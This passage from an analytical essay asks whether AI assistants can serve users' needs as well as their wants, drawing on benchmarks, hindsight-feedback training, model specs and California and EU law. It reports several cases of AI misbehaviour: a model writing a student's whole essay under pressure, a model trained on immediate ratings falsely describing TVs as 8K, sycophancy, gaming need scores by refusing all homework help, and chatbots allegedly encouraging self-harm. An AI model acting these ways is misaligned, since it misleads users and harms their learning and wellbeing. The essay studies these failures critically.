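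Such mistakes would be common even in a fairly accurate system. Suppose 1,000 people paste in a recursion exercise, of whom 300 need practice, and a system classifies 80% of each group correctly. It will flag 240 people who need practice and 140 who don't, so more than a third of its flags will be wrong. The harm depends on what the assistant does next. A professional programmer who is wrongly flagged loses a few seconds if she only has to decline a hint, but she would have good reason to be angry if the assistant refused to show her the code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that users should be able to edit proposals before the agent acts on them, which would further reduce the harm from errors.

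The amount of data these systems collect is harder to defend. NEON tracks people's locations and the places they visit, and Dawn takes screenshots that are likely to include other people's messages. Dawn discards screenshots that show sensitive web addresses, and its designers call for explicit consent. The PIGEON researchers replaced names with random codes and grouped locations into broad zones. This protects people in a research dataset, but a working service has to identify the customer it is advising.

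Some needs can be established with much less data. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave simulated users up to three unstated preferences, such as avoiding spicy food, and tested whether four models could discover them by asking questions. Success ranged from 32% to 98% depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences. All four models are now old, and the simulated users knew the answers and told the truth, which the student might not be able to do. But an assistant would learn more about her programming from a ten-minute test than from four days of screenshots. Inferring needs can also reduce how much data a system looks at. On 30 questions designed to test privacy, AURA never used a forbidden source of information, because it judged that plain factual questions needed no lookup, while the standard agent used one 26% of the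 time.

Manipulation is the most serious objection, because a need gives other people leverage that a passing want does not. If the price doubles, someone who wants a concert ticket can walk away, but someone who needs insulin can't. Human and Watkins point out that people trying to meet their needs are often vulnerable, and worry about algorithms that set the price of water or health care. In PIGEON's ethics statement, Lan and colleagues warn that others could use predicted needs to manipulate choices, exploit vulnerabilities through advertising or charge some customers more. A tutoring service that knew about the student's failed test and her deadline could double its price for her at eleven at night.

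Keeping AI needs-blind would not prevent this. A system that maximises sales can learn that people who type quickly at eleven at night will pay more, without recording why. If a system records needs explicitly, the student or an auditor can at least inspect the record. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed users what the model appeared to assume about them and let them change it. The 19 people who tried it, mostly students or researchers, appreciated it and found it helped them notice biased answers. A similar display could show the student which needs an assistant had attributed to her and let her delete any she rejected.

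She might also keep the record from the company altogether. Her university could hold the test result and the exam date, and give the assistant only the instruction to offer hints first. The assistant could then serve her need without being given the reason for the instruction. But the company might still infer from her messages that she has an exam, so this would protect her only if the company also agreed not to build its own record.

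## Whether meeting needs can be measured and trained for

A company that wanted its assistant to serve the programming student's need for competence would have to measure that need before it could use the measurement to train or choose a model. Psychologists, educational planners and engineers all have ways of measuring needs or wellbeing, but the student could do well on one measure and badly on another.

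### Questionnaires, tests and indicators

Psychologists who study Deci and Ryan's three needs usually measure them by questionnaire. The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale has 24 statements, which people rate from 1 (not true at all) to 5 (completely true). Half describe a need being met and half describe a need being frustrated, because feeling excluded is worse than having few close friends.

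| Need | Sample statement when met | Sample statement when frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake | Most of the things I do feel like "I have to" |
| Competence | I feel capable at what I do | I have serious doubts about whether I can do things well |
| Relatedness | I feel connected with people who care for me, and for whom I care | I feel excluded from the group I want to belong to |

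Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues introduced the scale in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (2015). They gave it to 1,051 people, aged 20 on average, in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, and its statements measured the same things in all four countries. Satisfaction of each need predicted wellbeing separately from the other two, and frustration of each predicted ill-being. These links were no weaker among people who had little desire to have the need met, as one would expect if the scale measures needs rather than wants. But people reported their wellbeing and how well their needs were met in the same survey, so a good mood could have raised both.

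The scale also measures how capable the student feels, which may differ from what she can do. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave teacher-designed hints, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hinting version did not score significantly lower. Users of the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so a questionnaire about competence would probably not have detected the harm to their learning.

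Scores also depend on which part of life the questions cover. *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (Peters, Calvo and Ryan, 2018) proposed separate questionnaires about a product's interface, the task it helps with and the user's life as a whole. An assistant that makes the student feel highly competent while she uses it could score well on the interface questionnaire but badly on the one about her life as a whole.

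Needs assessors such as Kaufman, who treat a need as a gap in results, would test a student to measure hers. Suppose her course requires her to solve eight of ten recursion problems on paper and she can solve two, so the gap is six. After three weeks with an AI assistant she can solve six, so two-thirds of the gap has closed. But if similar students without the assistant reach five by attending lectures, the assistant accounts for only one-sixth of the gap. The calculation is simple, but it requires a test at the start, a test at the end and a comparison group.

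AI can help measure needs. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a team in Burkina Faso that had Claude turn clinic registers into dashboards. More than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care, but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't yet measure a need, because some of the other women may not have been due yet or may have gone elsewhere.

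In 2020, the standards body IEEE published IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human wellbeing. A developer following it identifies the people affected, chooses indicators of wellbeing, collects data on those indicators, uses the results to improve the system, and repeats the process. The indicators cover twelve areas, including health, education, work, community and satisfaction with life. Measuring across these areas would show if an assistant improved a student's marks but left her isolated, which her exam results alone would miss. But the practice is voluntary and sets no pass mark, and a developer can choose indicators that provide little information about any particular need.

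By 2022 a developer could have used either of these tools, although Human and Watkins were right that measures of needs are inconsistent. Practitioners have also proposed other lists of needs. One, drawn from psychiatric practice, includes competence along with safety, affirmation, superiority, stimulation, meaning and libido. Nonviolent Communication, a method of resolving conflict, teaches people to separate their needs from their strategies for meeting them, much as Max-Neef separates needs from satisfiers. Its trainers use an inventory of needs with headings such as connection, play, peace and honesty. In *Toward Needs-Conscious Design*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2025) worked with 14 of these trainers and 13 ordinary users to apply the method to technology that helps people communicate. Participants worried about "Empathy Fog", uncertainty about how much care someone has put into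 a message that AI helped to write. If the student's friend has an assistant write her a kind message, a count of kind messages would overstate how well her need for relatedness is being met.

### Scoring how models treat people

Developers can't give every user an exam or a questionnaire after every change to a model. Several groups have therefore built benchmarks that score the model's behaviour, on the assumption that some kinds are good for people.

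HumaneBench, from the public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology, checks AI models' answers against eight principles, including respecting users' attention, enhancing human capabilities and putting long-term wellbeing first. Its researchers gave 15 models 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight (Rumage, 2025, *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*). They ran each model with no special instructions, with instructions to prioritise the principles and with instructions to disregard them. Three AI models judged the answers, alongside some manual scoring (Bellan, 2025, *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing*).

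All 15 models tested on HumaneBench behaved acceptably on most criteria by default. When told to disregard wellbeing, more than two-thirds became actively harmful, and only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave acceptably. The researchers meant this condition to imitate how users steer a model, but it more closely resembles a company giving a model bad instructions. It shows that some models would do little to protect users from the company operating them. One group chose the benchmark's principles, and a co-developer told Rumage that other cultures might want a humane AI to behave differently.

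*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark led by MIT Media Lab, adapts 26 sets of criteria, including HumaneBench, into 809 yes-or-no tests of behaviour. Of these, 460 cover helpful behaviour, such as encouraging a user to reflect, and 349 cover harmful behaviour, such as excessive flattery. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a teenage or adult user for up to six turns and tries to provoke a failure. GPT-5.6 Luna then judges from the conversation whether the behaviour occurred.

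| Model | Helpful behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided | Psychologically harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% | 58.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% | 51.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% | 23.6% |

The results for learning were the worst of all 14 areas. Across the ten models tested, helpful teaching behaviour appeared in 45.9% of the relevant conversations, and models avoided harmful behaviour in only 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated university student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay and described it as "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations, so its safeguards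 against academic fraud worked better than its safeguards for the student's learning. Overall, models did better with teenagers than with adults, but they were 26.7 percentage points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try by themselves.

The finding that models fail students five times out of six comes from tests in which simulated users pushed hard, so it may not hold in ordinary use. Experts rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 70.9% of sampled conversations. Some criteria may also be too strict. No model ever passed any of the seven tests of whether models avoid intruding on a user's planning, and a test that every model always fails can't help a developer choose between versions. Someone who thinks AI should serve what people want would object to the learning criteria themselves, which count doing a task for a student without teaching her as harmful, even if she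 insisted on it.

The results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the tests. In October 2026 all ten models were better at showing helpful behaviour than at avoiding harm. In an undated preview on the ImpactBench website, which used 14 older models, 375 tests and a different judge, every model was better at avoiding harm. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had outside experts check a sample of the October verdicts, and the majority opinion matched the AI judge in 83.3% of cases. But experts who rated the same conversations had low to moderate agreement with each other, between 0.12 and 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The October judge was also one of the tested models and came second, just behind another OpenAI model. This could reflect bias, although the preview also used an OpenAI judge and ranked Claude models first.

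Psychologists can take the place of simulated users. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes mPACT, a benchmark in which trained psychologists hold long conversations with chatbots, using scenarios written by licensed clinicians. Its maker, Mpathic, scores how well a model detects risk, interprets it and responds. Psychologists are probably better than a language model at playing someone who hints at despair without mentioning it. But Mpathic earns money by advising leading AI labs, including companies whose models it scores.

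ImpactBench's designers base it partly on self-determination theory, but they do not ask any student whether she feels competent or test whether she is. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* calls the tests "behavioral proxies" and adds that passing one about agency does not show that users become more autonomous. To find out whether models that score higher on learning also produce better exam results, researchers would have to run an experiment like Bastani and colleagues' with several models.

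### Feedback after the consequences

A user who rates an answer as soon as she has read it must guess how useful it will be. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards a model for making her guess too optimistic. They propose collecting the rating after she has seen the outcome.

Suppose the student rates each answer at ten times her chance of passing the exam. Tonight she can only estimate that chance, but after the exam she would give a 10 if she passed and a 0 if she failed.

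| Answer | Chance she believes she has | Her actual chance | Rating tonight | Average rating after the exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished code with a confident explanation | 80% | 30% | 8 | 3 |
| Hint | 50% | 70% | 5 | 7 |

Training on tonight's ratings favours giving her the code, because the assistant can raise those ratings by making her more confident. The assistant can raise the later ratings only by making her more likely to pass, so training on them favours giving her the hint.

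Since waiting for real consequences is slow, Liang and colleagues simulate them, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A person, real or simulated, talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A second model predicts the outcome of that decision without seeing how the assistant described it, and the person then gives a rating in light of the predicted outcome. The assistant therefore gains nothing by overselling an option, even if the prediction is wrong. Wrong predictions can still do harm. For example, if the second model predicted that people learn as much from reading a solution as from practising, training would again favour finished code.

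Liang and colleagues tested the method on small open models that recommended products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a buyer might require a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant could see which ones had it. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked the required feature and up to 1 if it had the feature and was cheap, while buying nothing scored 0. During training on immediate ratings, one model's satisfaction scores rose while the buyers' true benefit fell below zero. In one case it falsely described two televisions as having 8K resolution, while the model trained with hindsight answered that none of them did.

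They then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company comparing these chatbots by immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference and might have released the worse one. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but weaker evidence about needs. The researchers told each participant what to look for, so the true benefit measures how well a purchase met a stated want. Hindsight would not help a buyer who had asked for the wrong thing and never found out. Liang and colleagues also accept that a simple simulation may not be enough where causes and effects unfold over a long time, as in learning to program.

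Real outcomes avoid the errors of simulation. They are hard to use as a reward for single answers, since an exam result depends on hundreds of answers and on much else, but they are much easier to use for choosing between versions of an AI system. To detect a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 55% with conventional statistical standards, a company would need about 1,600 students on each version, which is very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users. However, the company must get the results from students or their universities, and it can't choose a version until after the exam. Research on designing AI for long-term wellbeing, and not only short-term satisfaction, has at least begun. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* describes a three-year, $3.6 million project on this.

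### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

A developer can also write principles for how a model should treat people and train the model to follow them. In one common method, a model compares answers by how well they fit the principles, and the results are used as the reward. The developer can also train the model on documents that explain the principles.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 covers a case close to the student's. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and not to encourage engagement or reliance that is bad for them. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude need not give a lesson to someone who asks for a piece of code. Reliance may not be acceptable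 if the person has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. Anthropic also warns Claude against paternalism, and says that Claude is central to the company's commercial success.

Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, models should not be sycophantic or pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, and in December it added principles for users under 18. In one of the spec's examples, a developer has told the model to act as a maths teacher and guide pupils with questions. When a pupil demands the full solution, the model should keep guiding. The pupil's need counts here because the developer has put it in the instructions.

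OpenAI made its clearest statement on engagement in an August 2025 blog post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, though it also tracked whether they returned. Two months later, the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of raising daily use by 5%. Even the better measure, whether people did what they came for, tracks wants rather than needs, since a student who comes for finished code and gets it has done what she came for.

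Written principles help only if training on them changes what the model does in situations the principles don't describe. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) tested this with older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct in a test of fictional dilemmas almost to zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped when used for training. Training on cases resembling the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

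This is encouraging for principles that come with reasons, but it concerns the model's own misconduct, and a scrupulously honest model can still do a student's homework. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic cautions that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Liang and colleagues' results are also mixed. Hindsight training on shopping alone raised a model's average score on tests of factual reliability from 0.44 to 0.50, but its sycophancy score barely changed, from 0.685 to 0.667.

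ImpactBench's results fit Lindsey's caution better than the hopes one might draw from Kutasov and colleagues. Anthropic's constitution covers reliance in detail, yet Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the essay, and both Claude models were slightly worse than Grok 4.6 at avoiding psychological harm. They were much better than DeepSeek's model, which could be due to the constitution or to other differences between the companies. To isolate the effect of the constitution's passages on wellbeing, Anthropic would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with those passages and one without, and compare how their users fared.

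### How much of the 2022 claim still holds

Human and Watkins count any system that takes some account of needs as needs-aware. Their claim that current AI systems are needs-blind is therefore out of date for Claude and ChatGPT, whose makers now have written policies about users' long-term interests. It is less clear how out of date the claim is in each of its three senses.

The claim that current AI systems are needs-blind is most outdated when it is about their input. Claude's training includes the idea that a user may need to learn to do what she is asking it to do, and a student's mention of an exam is enough to make that idea relevant. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that gives guiding questions instead of answers, though students can switch it off. But neither assistant has evidence of whether a student can write the function she asked for unaided, unless she or her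 university supplies it.

The claim that human needs are absent from the objective is partly out of date. If graders score answers against a constitution, the reward depends on someone's judgement of what is good for the user. The objective then includes the user's need indirectly, as it does with the teachers' scores for how well an answer would instruct a beginner. But neither company publishes how much weight such scores have relative to approval and use, and a sound signal can lose influence when a company adds another, as happened with GPT-4o.

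The claim holds up best for evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* introduces tests of how well its models follow its teen-safety principles, using difficult examples about self-harm, eating disorders, age-restricted goods, violence and sexual content. These bear on serious needs, since Doyal and Gough count health among the most basic, but they test the model's replies. OpenAI and MIT measured people's loneliness in their four-week trial, so a developer can evaluate needs directly when it chooses to. Neither company has published a rule that a new version must leave its users more competent or less lonely before release.

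### When a need score becomes the target

Training a model on a need score would reward it for raising the score by any means available. The competence questionnaire is the easiest to exploit. An assistant that constantly praised a student's ability could get her to agree more strongly that she feels capable, without teaching her anything. The company would then mistake sycophancy for need satisfaction, and training on the questionnaire would have the same problem as training on thumbs-up ratings.

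A model could satisfy ImpactBench's criteria just as superficially. It could pass a positive test for guiding questions by asking the student one question before giving her the code. The matching negative tests would catch this, which is a good reason to have both kinds. But a model could pass the negative tests by refusing all help with homework, including an explanation of an error message that would have saved her an hour.

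Exams are harder to fake, but a tutoring company could still raise its results by drilling students on past papers or persuading weak students not to sit the exam. If the score covered only competence, the model might also keep a student practising when she should be asleep or with her friends, as we would expect from the theorem about omitted attributes.

Companies can also game a benchmark without changing how a model behaves. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) cites work by Singh and colleagues on how undisclosed private testing can distort model rankings. Suppose a company has ten versions that are equally good for users, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about two points. If it tests all ten privately and publishes only the best score, that score will be about three points too high on average. This is more than the gap between GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude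 Sonnet 5 on ImpactBench's helpful behaviours.

The best protection is a measure that the company uses neither for training nor for choosing versions. The student's lecturer could give a random sample of the class a short written test each month and keep the questions from the company. If scores on the assistant's exercises rise while scores on the lecturer's test stay flat, the students have not become better programmers. Once the company starts using the test results to pick its next version, the protection ends and someone would have to write a new test.

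## Whether law and business arrangements can change what AI serves

A company could have a reliable test of whether the programming student has learned recursion and still release an assistant that finishes her homework instead of one that teaches her, because the first earns more. For the company to release the teaching version, someone has to make it more profitable or make the other one illegal. Legislators, prosecutors and buyers have begun trying to change what companies release, mostly with rules about harm.

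### California's companion chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This definition depends on what a system can do, not on how its maker markets it, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots too.

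The company operating such a chatbot must tell users it is an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise. It must also have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and remind users it knows to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. These rules don't change the objective, so a company can keep selecting for what brings users back each day as long as it issues the notices. The break reminder will also reach few people, since OpenAI puts teenagers' average use of ChatGPT at under 15 minutes a day, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

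An earlier draft of the bill required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or from encouraging more use, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) describes the aim as preventing "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally. Legislators dropped this clause, which came closest to regulating the objective, before the bill passed.

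In September 2026 California enacted a second statute, SB 1119, or Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). The enacted text limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. The rule on breaks would cover the companion app that urges departing users to stay, but only when the user is a child.

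The time limits affect the objective, because a company gains nothing from seeking a third hour of use that the limits don't allow a child, but the rule on flattery affects only what the chatbot writes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) describes a companion bill that would have defined sycophancy by its purpose or effect of "optimizing engagement". Under the enacted wording, an auditor must judge whether praise is disproportionate but need not ask why the model gives it.

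Adam's Law does more to change evaluation. Before releasing a new chatbot to children, a company must assess its risks, cite the public benchmarks it consulted and reduce the risks it finds. It must also submit to independent audits. Earlier versions of the bill would have had the attorney general publish an annual report on those audits (CalMatters, 2026), but the final version lets the attorney general request an audit report only for cause and keeps the report confidential.

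The law may also remove useful input, since it switches off a chatbot's memory of a child's past conversations by default. Preferences such as educational settings are exempt, so a school pupil could probably save an instruction to give hints first, but not a record of her mistakes. The university student is an adult, and the law would protect her only if the company applied the children's rules to everyone instead of checking ages. Even then, giving her finished code would hardly violate the law, because the harms it lists are physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination.

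There is no evidence yet that either law works. Companies do not have to file annual reports under SB 243 until July 2027, and the reports will include the number of referrals to crisis services but not how many people got help. Most duties under Adam's Law also start in July 2027, but it repeals the older rules for minors that January. California appears to require no break reminders during the six months in between.

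OpenAI supported Adam's Law. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called an early version a step in the right direction but opposed it unless amended, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* records a complaint that it would burden startups disproportionately. A better objection is that the two-hour limit applies equally to a child who uses a chatbot to revise and one who uses it to avoid people. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) repeats the view that companion chatbots can, at their best, support learning and ease loneliness. Parents can change the time limits, but a lonely child's parents may not be paying attention.

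### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to adults as well. It bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

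The word "effect" matters because selection can produce manipulation that nobody planned. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training. But a regulator has to prove every part of the definition. An experiment like the one by Salvi and colleagues on sponsored e-books can show that a group of people would have decided otherwise, but it would be much harder to show that a free book did anyone significant harm. The programming student has no case either, because the assistant gave her what she asked for and told her nothing false. The ban prohibits some ways of pursuing a commercial objective but doesn't change the objective itself.

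### Lawsuits and investigations

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. According to Levy, Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises the states' theory that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust. In AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), prosecutors call this a reckless pursuit of profit.

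So far, this legal version of the commercial explanation is only an allegation. OpenAI has admitted that its April 2025 update was sycophantic but not that it put profit before safety, and it describes its protections for young users as industry-leading. If the cases reach the stage where each side must hand over documents, the states could obtain the release records that would show how OpenAI weighed sycophancy against daily use.

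In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought similar information when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm. In October 2026 the CBS News article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the commission was also investigating whether the two companies had violated consumer protection law.

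Liability changes the objective by making harm cost companies money, and some evidence suggests that it changes products. In August 2026 Meta settled a trial over social media addiction by agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, Levy reports, and OpenAI now asks for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". We would expect both requests if a company that gives up engagement on its own loses users to its rivals.

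The same mechanism does little about slow harms. The FTC can treat a practice as unfair only if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The student could have avoided her injury by doing the exercise. A company that fears lawsuits will therefore work hardest on the harms that lawyers can prove, and may refuse useful help with anything that resembles those harms.

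Character.AI shows another limit. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) describes state and international investigations of the company and private lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The filing does not prove the allegations or show that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy.

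*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that bid over $32 million for the company's app, brand and models. Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence and other assets. The court must still approve the sale. If it does, the product will continue under a new owner, but injured families can recover only from what is left of the company that faced their claims. The threat of a large judgment is also a weaker deterrent for a company with few assets.

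### Whether an assistant could owe loyalty to its user

Some legal scholars would base the law on the relationship between a company and its users instead of a list of harms. Jack Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) argued that companies that collect people's personal information should owe them duties like those of doctors and lawyers. A client has to tell a lawyer secrets and usually can't judge the lawyer's work, so the law forbids the lawyer to exploit that dependence. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), by Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, proposed a duty of loyalty for technology companies. Such a duty would forbid a company to have its travel assistant recommend a flight at almost twice the price because the airline had paid the company.

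A duty of loyalty bears directly on the objective because it forbids the maker to put its own gain ahead of the user's interests. A duty of care instead requires reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. CalMatters' bill history shows that Adam's Law once included a general duty of care to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of the listed harms to minors. The summary of the final version omits this duty.

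The best evidence comes from financial advice. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi used differences between American states to study brokers who sell annuities. They found that a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest, raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. Such a duty may be harder to enforce for AI, because a court can compare the fees of two annuities far more easily than it can compare two explanations of recursion.

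The analogy with doctors fails partly because a patient can hold a doctor to account. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, describes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist during testing and promised to keep whatever the user shared confidential. The company then put users' conversations up for sale. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for handling such data, and Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the standard sale contract. The company has since promised not to transfer the data of users under 18. A human therapist could lose her licence for breaking a promise of confidentiality, but a chatbot isn't licensed, so any duty would have to fall on its maker.

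Unlike a doctor, though, the maker chooses one version for hundreds of millions of people, and a version that helps most of them may harm some. Lina Khan and David Pozen raise a more basic problem in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and they cannot also be loyal to its users if its profits depend on engagement. If a loyalty rule left the source of income alone, courts would have to police this conflict indefinitely.

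Even a loyal assistant might not teach the student. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer to explain enough for the client to make an informed decision, and then to respect the client's choice of goals. An assistant that followed these rules would mention the exam and hand over the code. Doctors can refuse a drug that a patient wants but does not need, and the refusal works because the patient can't buy the drug without a prescription. A student whose assistant refused to provide the code, though, could open another chatbot.

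### Paying for results

Buyers can change the objective without a new law if they pay for the outcome they want. Suppose a tutoring company can either do students' homework or teach them. If it does their homework, students subscribe longer, but fewer pass the exam.

| Per student | Finishing homework | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription income | $100 | $60 |
| Cost | $10 | $20 |
| Chance of passing | 30% | 70% |
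| Profit from subscriptions alone | $90 | $40 |
| Profit if a university adds $100 per pass | $120 | $110 |
| Profit if it adds $150 per pass | $135 | $145 |
| Profit if it pays $50 per pass and there are no subscriptions | $5 | $15 |

Teaching costs the company $50 in profit and raises the chance of a pass by 0.4, so adding a fee for each pass changes the company's choice only if the fee is above $125 ($50/0.4). A fee of $100 would give the company more money and leave the students no better off. If the fee replaces subscriptions, $50 is more than enough, because the company no longer earns anything by keeping students enrolled.

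The company could still earn more by choosing students who are likely to pass anyway. A student with a 90% chance of passing however she studies brings in $225 if the company finishes her homework and collects $150 per pass, compared with $145 for teaching an ordinary student. The university can remove most of this advantage by paying only for passes above the number it would expect without teaching. For ordinary students, this lowers the university's bill from $105 to $60 each. Teaching them still earns the company more than finishing their homework, because the change reduces its income by $45 either way.

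Evidence from job training suggests caution about rewarding AI companies for measured outcomes. In *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), Heckman, Heinrich and Smith studied an American programme that rewarded training centres for their trainees' results. The short-term measures were only weakly related to the programme's long-term effects, and sometimes negatively related, though centres did little damage by selecting easy cases. AI companies already sell some outcomes. In 2023 the software company Intercom began charging 99 cents for each customer query its chatbot resolved. It could count a query as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help, so customers who had given up could be counted along with satisfied ones.

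### Needs that buyers cannot pay for

An outcome fee doesn't help students whose schools can't afford it, unless someone else pays. Suppose an AI tutor that teaches programming in a minority language would cost $20 million to build, and two million students could pay $1 each. No company would build it for $2 million in revenue. If governments promised $20 for each of the first million students to pass an independent test, a company could earn up to $22 million, including the students' payments. Taxpayers would pay nothing if no students passed.

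Donors used a similar promise, called an advance market commitment, to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder report in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that donors pledged $1.5 billion, companies developed three vaccines, and more than 150 million children received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. It is hard to know how many of those lives the commitment itself saved. Médecins Sans Frontières objected that the commitment subsidised Pfizer and GSK, which already had vaccines close to market.

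The promise let vaccine makers earn revenue by serving people who could not afford the vaccine. Neither a ban on manipulation nor a duty of loyalty can create such revenue. The promise depended on buyers being able to specify a good vaccine in advance, and a good tutor is harder to specify. Public funding also gives officials some power to define needs, though less if pupils can choose among several tutors that qualify for payment.

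### Corporate form

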